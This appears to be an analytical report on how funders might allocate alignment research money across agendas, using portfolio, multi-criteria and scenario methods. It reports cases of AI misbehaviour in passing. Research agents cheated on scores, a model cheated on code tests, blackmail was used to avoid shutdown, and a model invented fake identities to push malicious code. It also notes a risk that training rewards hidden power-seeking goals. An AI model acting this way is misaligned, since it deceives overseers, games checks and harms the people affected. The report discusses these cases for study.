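# Allocating alignment research effort across agendas under conflicting future scenarios

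## What is being decided and why it is hard

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers pursue many separate agendas, each with its own methods and its own account of how it would reduce risk. In pragmatic interpretability, for example, researchers read a model's internal activity with light tools such as probes, which are small detectors that each pick up one property. They hope to quickly build monitors that can catch problems such as hidden goals (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, *Pragmatic interpretability*, 2025).

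The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a yearly catalogue of the field, covers about 70 agendas for the twelve months to November 2025. The boundaries between them are loose. According to the review's *Methodology*, work counts as an agenda if it shares "similar methods, similar aims, or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Some agendas have clear leadership and a plan, while others are large bodies of work that nobody steers.

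A portfolio is a set of agendas funded together, with the amount given to each. Nobody draws one up for the whole field. Foundations, governments and AI companies each pay for part of the work, and they apply no common filter for projects that also make AI more capable, as *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) points out. Each has its own way of choosing:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, gives the reading to a panel. In each round, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the funders agree on four to twelve "Recommenders", who work through the applications with them in a simulation app. The funders keep the last word.
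- Another philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, has written a research agenda of its own, which begins with understanding and forecasting misalignment in the most advanced systems.
- Governments fund research, and some also try to steer other people's money. Singapore convened scientists in May 2026 to agree on priorities, and Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is the result.
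- AI companies divide computing power as well as cash. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that starts with 50 percent of its computing power in research on stronger models, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. These shares are assumptions, but they show what safety research competes with.

Researchers allocate effort too when they pick a topic. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) lists a shortage of people with the right skills among the field's bottlenecks, so a few researchers changing direction can matter as much as a grant.

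All of them face the same conflict. Take an agenda that improves the methods companies use to train models today. It pays if powerful systems come soon and resemble today's, because the better method will then already be in use on the kind of system that is dangerous. If powerful systems come late and work on other principles, much of that effort may be wasted. Now take an agenda in mathematical theory, which tries to prove things about any sufficiently capable agent, whatever its design. Its results could carry over to unfamiliar systems, but half a theory protects nobody. It pays only if there is time to finish it. (Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, was already arguing from such differences in assumptions that the field should hedge its bets.)

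Much depends on the timeline, meaning the time left until AI systems are capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a broad range of timelines as plausible, including some that end before 2030. It concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach, one they could put in place if the short timelines prove correct. That is sensible for a company that may have to use whatever methods exist when such systems arrive. A foundation has more freedom, and could reasonably expect companies to fund the urgent work anyway and spend its own money on the slow work.

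### Why the choice is hard

Allocating alignment research effort is harder than most funding decisions made under uncertainty because experts disagree about the future, researchers can rarely tell whether their work has succeeded before that success is needed, and the agendas affect one another's value.

Forecasting has improved, but disagreement about dates remains. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that several independent methods now point to earlier arrival than they used to, and treats this as a real signal. It also recommends that decision makers acknowledge irreducible uncertainty and favour investments that are useful across scenarios. This is good advice, but it does not help when the options are like the two agendas above, each strong in one future and weak in the other.

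Success in alignment research is hard to observe because a researcher has to show that a technique will work on a system that does not exist yet. A drug company, by contrast, can run a trial, and an energy ministry can look up the price of a solar panel. Tests on current models give some evidence, but data on how advanced AI behaves are scant, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes that ignorance itself becomes a key variable. The same gap affects formal models. In the model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the final AI system is about 57 times as hazardous as the ceiling permits unless safety research reduces the hazard. Meeting the ceiling would require halving the hazard nearly six times, and nobody knows how much research one halving takes.

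The value of each agenda depends on the others, mainly because they can share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares safety techniques by their failure modes, the conditions under which a technique has a real chance of not working, and finds that many of these may be common to several techniques. All but one of the alignment methods reviewed are vulnerable to the same problem, that good behaviour learned in training may not generalise to new situations. A funder who assessed techniques one at a time would also miss pairs in which each technique prevents failures that the other does not. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and representation engineering, which reads and adjusts a model's internal states, would together prevent almost all the failure modes on the list, provided that the two are compatible.

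### Three methods from elsewhere

Portfolio decision analysis is a family of methods for choosing a set of projects under a budget instead of judging each project alone. The methods start with a list of candidates, the cost and estimated benefit of each, the budget, and any rules about which projects need or exclude one another. They produce a recommended set or a shortlist of sets, often with a plot of how much more a larger budget would achieve. Liesiö, Salo and colleagues (2021), in *Portfolio Decision Analysis*, trace the research to the 1950s and to earlier work on capital budgeting, financial portfolios and scoring models for projects. Three of them gave the field its present name in 2011. The methods need computers because the number of possible portfolios grows quickly, with thirty yes-or-no projects giving about a billion combinations. Liesiö and colleagues also warn that the approach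 suits problems with an agreed list of options, and that strategic problems may be too poorly defined for it. Alignment research is close to that limit because its agendas are loosely defined.

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) covers methods for scoring options on several criteria and combining the scores openly. An analyst starts with the options, the criteria, a score for each option on each criterion, and a weight for each criterion. In the simplest version the overall value of an option is the weighted sum

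$$V = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n$$

where $s_j$ is its score on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. The result is a value for every option, along with a record of the weights that produced it, so that a critic can change a weight and see what happens. One of its main roots is multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in 1976. Organisations often use several criteria because their real goal is too far away to measure. Morton, Keisler and Salo (2016), in *Multicriteria Portfolio Decision Analysis for Project Selection*, give the example of early drug development, where nobody can model the eventual market and companies score unmet medical need instead. Alignment funders are in much the same position. Few could trace a grant all the way to a change in the probability of catastrophe.

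A scenario is a consistent description of one possible future, used here to test a portfolio. Scenario planners start from outside forces they cannot control and work them into a few coherent stories, typically three or four, that are not meant as predictions. They leave their own options out of the stories so that they can test every option against the same ones. The best-known version of the method comes from Kees van der Heijden and his colleagues at the oil company Shell. Stewart, French and Rios (2013), in *Integrating Multicriteria Decision Analysis and Scenario Planning*, see a weakness in how planners judge their strategies against the stories, usually with no formal analysis and no check on consistency. Multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) can supply both. With scenarios, the MCDA analyst doesn't have to write down a single probability distribution over everything that might happen.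 The analyst can instead score the options separately within each scenario, where the future is definite enough to reason about.

### Why a ranking can pick the wrong set

The usual way to spend a budget is to score every project and fund the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. Suppose that a funder can afford two of three safety techniques, and that one working technique is enough to prevent a disaster. Techniques A and B each fail 10 percent of the time, and C fails 30 percent of the time, so a funder who ranks them by score would choose A and B. But if the same condition defeats both A and B, the pair still fails 10 percent of the time, and the second technique adds nothing. If C fails for unrelated reasons, A and C together fail only 3 percent of the time (0.10 × 0.30), so the best pair includes the technique with the lowest score.

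Morton and colleagues say that separate scores can safely be added up under a condition they call between-project independence. Roughly, this means that a decision maker's preference between two versions of a project doesn't depend on what else is in the portfolio. They show how the condition can fail with the example of a couple furnishing a flat. A table and chairs cost less as a set, a large refrigerator leaves no room for a small one, and a television is worth more to people who have a sofa. Baker, Bosetti and Anadon, in *Energy Policy Special Issue on Defining Robust Energy R&D Portfolios*, note similar links in energy research, where solar power and storage may be complements, while nuclear power and carbon capture may be substitutes. A ministry that ranked the four separately could easily pay for the same benefit twice.

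### Risk and deep uncertainty

Under risk, decision-makers agree on the probabilities, so they can choose the portfolio with the highest expected value. Under deep uncertainty, several sets of probabilities are defensible, and no evidence settles which is right. Each set is called a belief, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes, which might come from one expert or one team.

The standard example comes from clean energy. *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, by Baker, Bosetti and Salo, uses the results of three projects, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Harvard and the Italian research foundation FEEM. Each team used a structured procedure, called elicitation, to get experts' numerical estimates of the future costs of low-carbon technologies at different levels of research spending. The projects produced different probability distributions for these costs, and earlier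 disagreements of this kind had led to different advice on what to fund.

The traditional remedy is to merge the beliefs into one, which makes the arithmetic easy. But if one expert gives short timelines a probability of 80 percent and another gives them 20 percent, the average is 50 percent, which neither accepts. A calculation based on that average would not show how differently the two experts judge the portfolio it recommends. Baker and colleagues keep the beliefs separate and discard a portfolio only if some other portfolio does better under every belief. Their approach still requires probabilities, and they set aside the more extreme case in which nobody can offer any. Alignment seems to fit the milder case, since experts do give probabilities but disagree about them.

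### What exists for alignment

The full method would compare whole portfolios of agendas in several scenarios and under several beliefs. No one seems to have published a complete application of it to alignment, though several of its parts are in print.

Scoring research areas is the most developed approach. O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 experts to rate areas from a list of 105 on importance and tractability, each from 1 to 5, and multiplied the averages. The experts rated each area separately, so the results cannot show which areas belong together. The tractability question asked whether 10 million dollars over two years would bring significant progress, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge puts slow research at a disadvantage. In effect, the survey scored the areas for a funder who wants quick progress. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it really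 knows, scored 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for tractability.

Other work models future scenarios more carefully but doesn't compare research agendas. Gan uses regret to pick a fixed division of computing power before anyone knows how safety research works. Regret is the gap between what a choice achieves in a scenario and the best that could have been achieved there. In that model, committing early has little downside unless safety work also makes AI more capable. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* typically finds that a funder should spend 5 to 35 percent of its funds a year this decade, with the fastest spending if timelines are short and safety is hard. Neither distinguishes between agendas within safety research. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* does compare separate options across timelines and degrees of alignment difficulty,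 but the options are strategies for governments.

The nearest thing in regular use may be the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process. Its Recommenders give each application a marginal utility function, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). This curve shows how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. It is far more informative than a rank, but each curve describes only one application.

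Put together, the method has these steps:

1. List the agendas, and find out what others already fund.
2. Choose a few futures that would favour different agendas.
3. Score each agenda in each future.
4. Get the judgements behind the scores from experts, and keep a record of where they disagree.
5. Compare whole portfolios across the futures and beliefs.
6. Decide how far to spread the money.
7. Decide what to find out first, and when to move the money.
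8. Check whether methods like these have improved decisions in fields that have used them for longer.

This report uses the example of a hypothetical fund with 60 million dollars and five candidate programmes that cost 20 million each. The fund can pay for three, which gives ten possible sets, and it has to choose one without knowing whether powerful systems will come soon and resemble today's or come late and work quite differently.

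## Listing the agendas and what others already fund

A funder can choose only from the agendas on its list, so making the list is part of the decision. People have divided alignment research into very different lists. O'Brien and colleagues used 105 areas. Open Philanthropy (2025), the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, asked for proposals in about twenty. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety has 74 agendas, excluding its entries for companies.

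Sources also group agendas differently. Scientist AI is a plan for powerful systems that model the world but pursue no goals of their own. The Shallow Review files it under "safety by construction". Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment theory and experiments, counts it as scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check.

### How finely to divide the field

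Listing "interpretability" as a single option groups together different kinds of work, such as reverse engineering a network to work out step by step what algorithm it runs, and building a quick probe for one kind of deception. A funder who expects powerful systems soon would probably want to fund the probes and skip the reverse engineering, but a single entry wouldn't show that choice.

Splitting an agenda makes sense only when a funder could pay for one part without the other and some plausible future would favour one part. The Shallow Review has separate entries for filtering harmful text out of training data and for improving the data on how people rate a model's answers. No obvious future favours one over the other, so a small funder could treat them as one option.

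Fine divisions also take up experts' time. Scoring 74 agendas in three futures takes 222 judgements, or 666 at three levels of funding, and few experts would give the last hundred much thought. A funder can use a long inventory to check that it has missed nothing, then merge the entries into perhaps ten candidates to compare.

Each candidate should be listed at several funding levels. The first few million dollars may pay for the best team in the area, and the next few for people who would have done similar work anyway. A single figure would hide the point where extra money adds little. The drug company SmithKline Beecham asked its project teams for several plans at different budgets. Grantmakers already do this informally. They may ask an applicant for a budget that expands one line of work and shrinks another, according to *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026). Adding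 funding levels means there are more portfolios to compare. If the fund in the running example could also give a programme 10 million dollars, it would have 45 ways to spend its money instead of ten.

The list also needs to record how the agendas depend on one another. Resolution gives debate as an example. Theorists may show that honest argument is a stable outcome of the debate game, but this is useless if practical training never reaches that outcome, and learning theory is needed to find out whether it does. Learning theory, in turn, may identify when in training to intervene but not what behaviour to aim for. Oversight methods could supply that target.

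For each link, a funder should record which agenda depends on which, whether it needs the other or merely benefits from it, and who made the claim. The source matters because people who describe links often have a stake in them. For example, Resolution argues that a single large organisation should house many agendas, and it bases much of its case on the links between them.

### What the Shallow Review shows

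The Shallow Review estimates that reverse engineering of networks has 100 to 200 full-time workers and Scientist AI has 1 to 10. Control, which develops ways to get useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to cause harm, has 5 to 50. The review gives no estimate for eleven agendas and only a lower limit of 100 for three others.

The review also labels most agendas by target case, meaning how hard an alignment problem they are designed for:

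| Target case | Agendas | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 25 | Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour |
| Pessimistic | 19 | Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model |
| Worst | 18 | Control |
| No label | 12 | Pragmatic interpretability |

The field looks less well hedged when counted by people than by agendas. The three agendas estimated to have at least 100 workers, with no upper limit, all have the average-case label. They are safeguards around deployed models, tests of capabilities, and deliberate attacks on models. Reverse engineering is the big exception, with a worst-case label and the largest range of any agenda. Pure theory is much smaller. The review lists nine theory agendas, and the eight with estimates total between 14 and 73 people.

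These numbers are rough. For the 60 agendas with both a lower and an upper limit, the lower limits add up to about 840 and the upper limits to about 2,570. Neither total is a headcount, because the same person can appear under several agendas. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the main post behind the inventory, says that its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They also say they mostly capture work on problems that people can already write papers about, so early and unusual ideas are probably undercounted. The target-case labels are their best guesses.

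*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also contains mistakes. A commenter whose group's work it covers reported that the entry listed outputs with invented titles and a critique that did not exist. A funder can use the inventory to see that reverse engineering has many more people than Scientist AI, but not to tell whether control is larger than debate, and should call a few research leaders before relying on any single number.

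### The money in 2026

The inventory stops at November 2025, and funding has grown very quickly since. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the foundation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field at 168 million dollars in 2024 and 351 million in 2025. It expects to pass a billion in 2026. (The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives a figure of over 400 million for 2025, so the totals depend on what one includes.)

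Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, which has no other funder for now. The funding is released in stages. $108 million is firm, and Resolution gets the other $52 million only if hiring goes well and it needs the computing power. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, about as many people as the Shallow Review found in those eight theory agendas combined. Not all of the new staff will be theorists, but this one grant has made the inventory partly out of date.

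The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads the Alignment Project, with money from governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a first round with more than 800 applications, 101 shortlisted proposals and 60 awards. Total funding is 27 million pounds (about 36 million dollars), less than a quarter of the Resolution grant. The awards cover mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields, and average at most 450,000 pounds.

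Spending inside AI companies is harder to estimate. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 percent of staff at each of five leading companies, and that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting models until their outputs improve. The qualification is needed because this work also improves a commercial product. At least one direct figure exists for computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate of 6 percent for the week of 13 to 20 July. The starting shares assumed in Gan's model give safety about 9 percent of research computing power, somewhat higher than Anthropic's estimate for that week. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes releasing such figures to the public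 regularly, which would help outside funders a great deal.

Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time, though he spent twenty minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. If the estimate is about right, a billion dollars a year in charitable grants would come to between $17 million and $33 million per grantmaker.

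### What the next dollar adds

The additional value of a grant is what the money adds, given what others will fund. It can differ greatly from the value of the agenda as a whole. Let $V(x)$ be the value that an agenda produces with total funding $x$. If others will give it $b$ and the fund gives $g$, the additional value is

$$V(b + g) - V(b)$$

This invented example has two agendas, one popular and one neglected. The table gives the total value of each at different funding levels, in arbitrary units.

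| Total funding (million dollars) | Popular agenda | Neglected agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 18 |
| 40 | 60 | 30 |
| 60 | 70 | 37 |
| 80 | 75 | 41 |

The agenda that is better overall can be the worse choice for additional funding. The popular agenda is better at every level of funding, and an expert would rate it above the neglected one. But if other funders already give the popular agenda 60 million dollars and the neglected one nothing, another 20 million would raise the popular agenda only from 70 to 75, but would raise the neglected one from 0 to 18 if spent there instead.

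The answer also depends on how other funders react. Suppose a second foundation was about to give the neglected agenda 20 million dollars. If it goes ahead regardless, the fund's own 20 million takes that agenda from 18 to 30, a gain of 12. But the second foundation might see the grant, decide the problem is solved, and move its money to the popular agenda. The neglected agenda then stays at 18 and the popular one rises to 75, so the fund's grant has in effect added 5 units to the popular agenda, which economists call crowding out.

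Funders can limit this by sharing their plans or by adding money to something another funder has already chosen. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes its £5.6 million for the Alignment Project as funding more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved, without creating a new programme or changing how the project selects proposals. At the highest possible average award, the money would fund about twelve extra projects. Its additional value is roughly the value of those projects, assuming that the other backers didn't give less because OpenAI gave more.

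Crowding out also happens through hiring. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found organisations is holding up funding, and that its own recruiting of these people may make the shortage worse. If a new group hires ten researchers from existing groups, the field gains only the difference between their new work and their old work, which is less than ten researchers' worth. That difference could still be large, because the new group can offer more computing power and better engineering.

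#### Gaps

The opposite problem is that every funder may leave an agenda to the others. In the example, if the fund and the second foundation each expect the other to pay for the neglected agenda, it gets nothing and 18 units are lost. OpenAI says companies are well placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. An agenda that needs the newest models to test an unfashionable theory fits neither description, so each group could leave it to the other. Resolution thinks that safety research at the companies has already collapsed into "too few total bets".

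Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only 6 that address the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist shutdown or modification. That is a reason to look more closely at the second problem, although six well-staffed agendas could easily produce more research than 24 small ones.

Some funding gaps come from donors' preferences. Coefficient Giving says it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that its main donor, Good Ventures, decides not to pursue, which leaves them open to other funders. But 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns of adverse selection, since other funders may have turned a proposal down for good reasons. The easiest way for a newcomer to find out why a project has no funding is to ask those funders.

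#### How fast the field can absorb money

Coefficient Giving's commitments will have grown about sixfold in two years. The number of experienced alignment researchers can't have grown nearly as fast, and some of the extra money pays for higher salaries and more computing power. Resolution, for example, pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer. High salaries may be the right way to attract people from AI companies, but they mean that doubling the budget less than doubles the amount of work done.

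Funders disagree somewhat about where the limit lies. Hazell regularly saw plausible proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to assess them. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants for Coefficient Giving under its old name, agreed in 2025 that a lack of grantmakers had held back funding. But when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, Favaloro wrote, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. Both could be true, since a grantmaker with more time can also help a half-formed project become ready. (Hazell and 80,000 Hours are both trying to persuade people to become grantmakers, and Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so they have some reason to stress the shortage of staff.)

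Even more money may come after two AI companies list on the stock market, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give 37 to 100 billion dollars a year to all causes once the companies are public. AI safety might get only a small part of that, and nobody knows when. Still, a fund with 60 million dollars today should consider what later billions will not be able to buy. Coefficient Giving's answer is time, because an organisation needs months or years to hire and plan, which makes money now worth more to it than money in two years.

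### Whether researchers are still the scarce resource

AI agents can now do some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested them on ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, compliance with harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score on several benchmarks. It then posted the result for the other agents to build on. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

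The agents reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. For every failure, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The researchers covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it is partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. An agent cost about 4 dollars an hour to run, against 150 dollars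 for a researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore costs 960 dollars, excluding the training chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time costs 1,200 dollars.

Ideas for fixing a measurable failure are now easy to generate, and researchers' guidance may not add much. Chen and colleagues started 30 agent runs from human ideas and 30 without them, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents did need good measurement, because when they worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. So somebody has to notice a failure, work out what it consists of and build several different tests for it. Somebody also has to watch the agents, since 39 of their 1,601 methods involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

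Much alignment research has no benchmark, and the scarce resource there may be people who can tell whether a result is right. Bowkis and colleagues make this case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that even if no AI system sabotages the work, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, which would leave developers confident in a system that was not aligned. More agents would not help, and could make matters worse by producing so much convincing work that no one could check it all.

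Resolution is betting that theory eases the problem, because proofs screen out bad ideas better than experiments do. It expects AI to do much of the mathematics, and cites the refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as a sign of what models can do. It concedes that its proofs will be about simplified settings, and that models cannot yet judge which theorems are worth proving. Two of its founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, helped write *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, so they know the objections well.

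For each agenda, a funder should ask what would run out first if its budget doubled. For fixing known failures, it might be good benchmarks or computing power, and for theory it might be the few people who can judge whether a definition captures what matters. Portfolio methods can handle this by adding a second limit alongside the budget, such as the expert hours available for checking. Two programmes that each cost 20 million dollars may need very different amounts of expert time.

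### The five programmes

The fund in the running example has merged its long list into five invented programmes. The table lists each one with its closest real counterparts in the Shallow Review and their estimated full-time staff in 2025.

| Programme | The work | Nearest real agendas and staff | Who pays for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: post-training methods | Adjusting a model after its main training so that it behaves as intended | Iterative alignment, over 500 | Most of the industry |
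| I: interpretability-based monitoring | Reading a model's internal activity as it runs, to catch deception and other problems | Pragmatic interpretability, 30–60; monitoring concepts, 50–100 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Coefficient Giving, universities |
| O: scalable oversight | Debate and other ways to supervise work that people can't easily check | Debate, no estimate; using weak models to supervise stronger ones, 2–20 | Google and other AI companies |
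| T: theory with guarantees | Proving that a training process leads to safe behaviour under stated assumptions | Asymptotic guarantees, 5–10; the learning-theoretic agenda, 3 | UK AISI, Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund and others |
| N: new architectures | Designing AI systems that are safe because of how they are built | Scientist AI, 1–10; Guaranteed-Safe AI, 10–100 | The UK research agency ARIA, Coefficient Giving and others |

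Each programme would cost 20 million dollars on top of what others already spend, so the fund has to estimate how much value each grant would add. This is hardest for P, because companies have commercial reasons to improve their training methods and might well do the same work without the grant. P also depends on optimistic assumptions. Arb Research's summary of the case for iterative alignment includes the ideas that today's language models might scale to general intelligence, that alignment is easier than the relevant capabilities, and that a model would find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt.

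T looks the most neglected in the table, but Resolution's 160 million dollars arrived after the Shallow Review made its estimates, and much of that money will go to theory and oversight. The fund should ask Resolution which lines of work it plans to leave out before deciding how neglected O and T still are. It should also note beside O that people may need results from T before they can rely on debate.

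## Choosing the futures to plan for

The fund in the running example now has five programmes and needs futures to test them against. A future is worth including only if it could change the choice. For example, according to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), China will probably have more influence over AI if powerful systems come late. That matters to someone deciding whether to build up safety research in China, but it hardly affects the choice between theory and interpretability, so the fund can ignore it.

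### Building scenarios that separate the options

An analyst can build a useful set in four steps:

1. Pick the uncertainties that would change the ranking of the agendas.
2. Give each uncertainty a few possible values and combine them.
3. Drop combinations that contradict themselves.
4. Merge futures that favour the same choice.

For alignment research, four uncertainties clearly pass the first test: when powerful systems will arrive, how hard they will be to align, whether they will resemble today's systems, and whether developers will accept safety measures that cost them money or slow them down. If each has two possible values, there are 16 combinations.

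If powerful systems arrive within a few years, developers have little time to invent a new kind of system, so "soon" and "unlike today's" are unlikely to occur together. Dropping the four combinations that contain both leaves 12. If alignment is easy, modest measures are enough, so it makes no difference whether developers would accept demanding ones. Merging the three pairs that differ only on that point leaves nine.

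The analyst can also drop a future that lies between two others if every portfolio's score in it is about the average of that portfolio's scores in the outer two. A portfolio that beats another in both outer futures will then beat it in the middle one too.

### Whether future systems will resemble today's

The main axis in Krakovna's 2017 list of assumptions on which safety researchers differ was whether future systems will use algorithms similar to current ones. If they will, experiments on current systems are a good use of effort; otherwise, theory and alternative designs look better.

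The list had three more entries: how abstractly to approach a problem, whether to specify a goal directly or have the system learn it from data, and whether to build AI from separate modules. Researchers decide the first two, so those belong in the list of agendas and not in the scenarios.

The years since 2017 are a small test of the similarity assumption. Krakovna's example of recent progress was AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go. Today's leading models are quite different and start by learning from a vast amount of human text. But Krakovna also predicted that a general system based on reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, would game its rewards in cleverer ways than the agents of the time. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, tended to cheat on the test cases for its code. So at least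 one problem survived a large change in design. "Medium similarity", one of the assumptions Krakovna thought researchers were neglecting, describes what happened fairly well.

### How hard alignment will be

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divided the future by difficulty alone, into three cases.

| Case | What is true | What research should do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are largely sufficient | Deal with misuse and social disruption |
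| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful systems, and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Collect the evidence and sound the alarm |

Anthropic aimed mainly at the intermediate case, where it thought research would make the most difference. In the fully pessimistic case, none of the fund's five programmes could make a powerful system safe, so the fund would do better to look outside its list, perhaps at policy work. Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic futures might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so a funder can't simply wait to see which case is true.

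Two researchers at Anthropic have since reached rather different conclusions, and Leike is the more hopeful. Anthropic tests its models with an auditing agent, an AI system that tries to get a model to misbehave while another model judges the result. In these tests, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was much better aligned than the models released that May. Simple remedies had large effects. For example, adding some training data aimed at agentic misalignment, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, almost eliminated it in the company's tests.

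Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, agrees that current models are mostly well aligned, but argues that the difficult problems have yet to appear. In early 2024 Hubinger listed three ways in which training might produce a misaligned system:

- Learning to predict text might do it without any further training. Hubinger gave this a 5 to 10 percent chance of being catastrophic, and has since lowered it to 1 to 5 percent.
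- Later training might bring out a harmful character that the model had learned to imitate (10 to 15 percent). This has happened, but so far in forms that people can easily spot.
- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, might reward a system for seeking power and hiding its goals (20 to 25 percent). Hubinger still worries most about this one, and thinks developers have done too little of this training to test it.

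Leike and Hubinger agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. They disagree mainly about what comes next. Leike thinks developers only need to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one, which people can still check, and then let it work out how to align stronger systems. Hubinger supports this plan but doubts it is enough, because the AI researcher might itself be hard to align and a race might leave it too little time.

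Later evidence is mixed. Forethought suggests that the current way of building AI may be unusually safe, since models absorb human values from text. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, a newer model than those Leike describes, invented fake identities during a UK AISI test to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. A fund should therefore plan for both an easy and a hard future.

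### How soon powerful systems will arrive

The best recent evidence on timing is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and conducted about fifteen staff interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

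The main measure combines many benchmarks and gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result also may not extend to messy, hard-to-grade tasks, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, and found no bottleneck holding progress back.

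Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would require. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.) Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, their pace has to more than double for the total to double. If they supplied half of the earlier growth, for instance, they must now improve three times as fast:

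$$0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2$$

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, it must speed up nine times to triple the pace of progress. Cotra uses a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises the estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find. If faster research also leads to better AI researchers, the gains could compound, and a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

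The estimate is sensitive to its starting point. With METR's figure of 1.4 instead of 2, algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast, which requires labour to speed up only about threefold (1.8²). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds faster progress on three of four measures, but links this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new type of model could cause a jump and a steeper trend without the runaway growth in Cotra's extrapolation.

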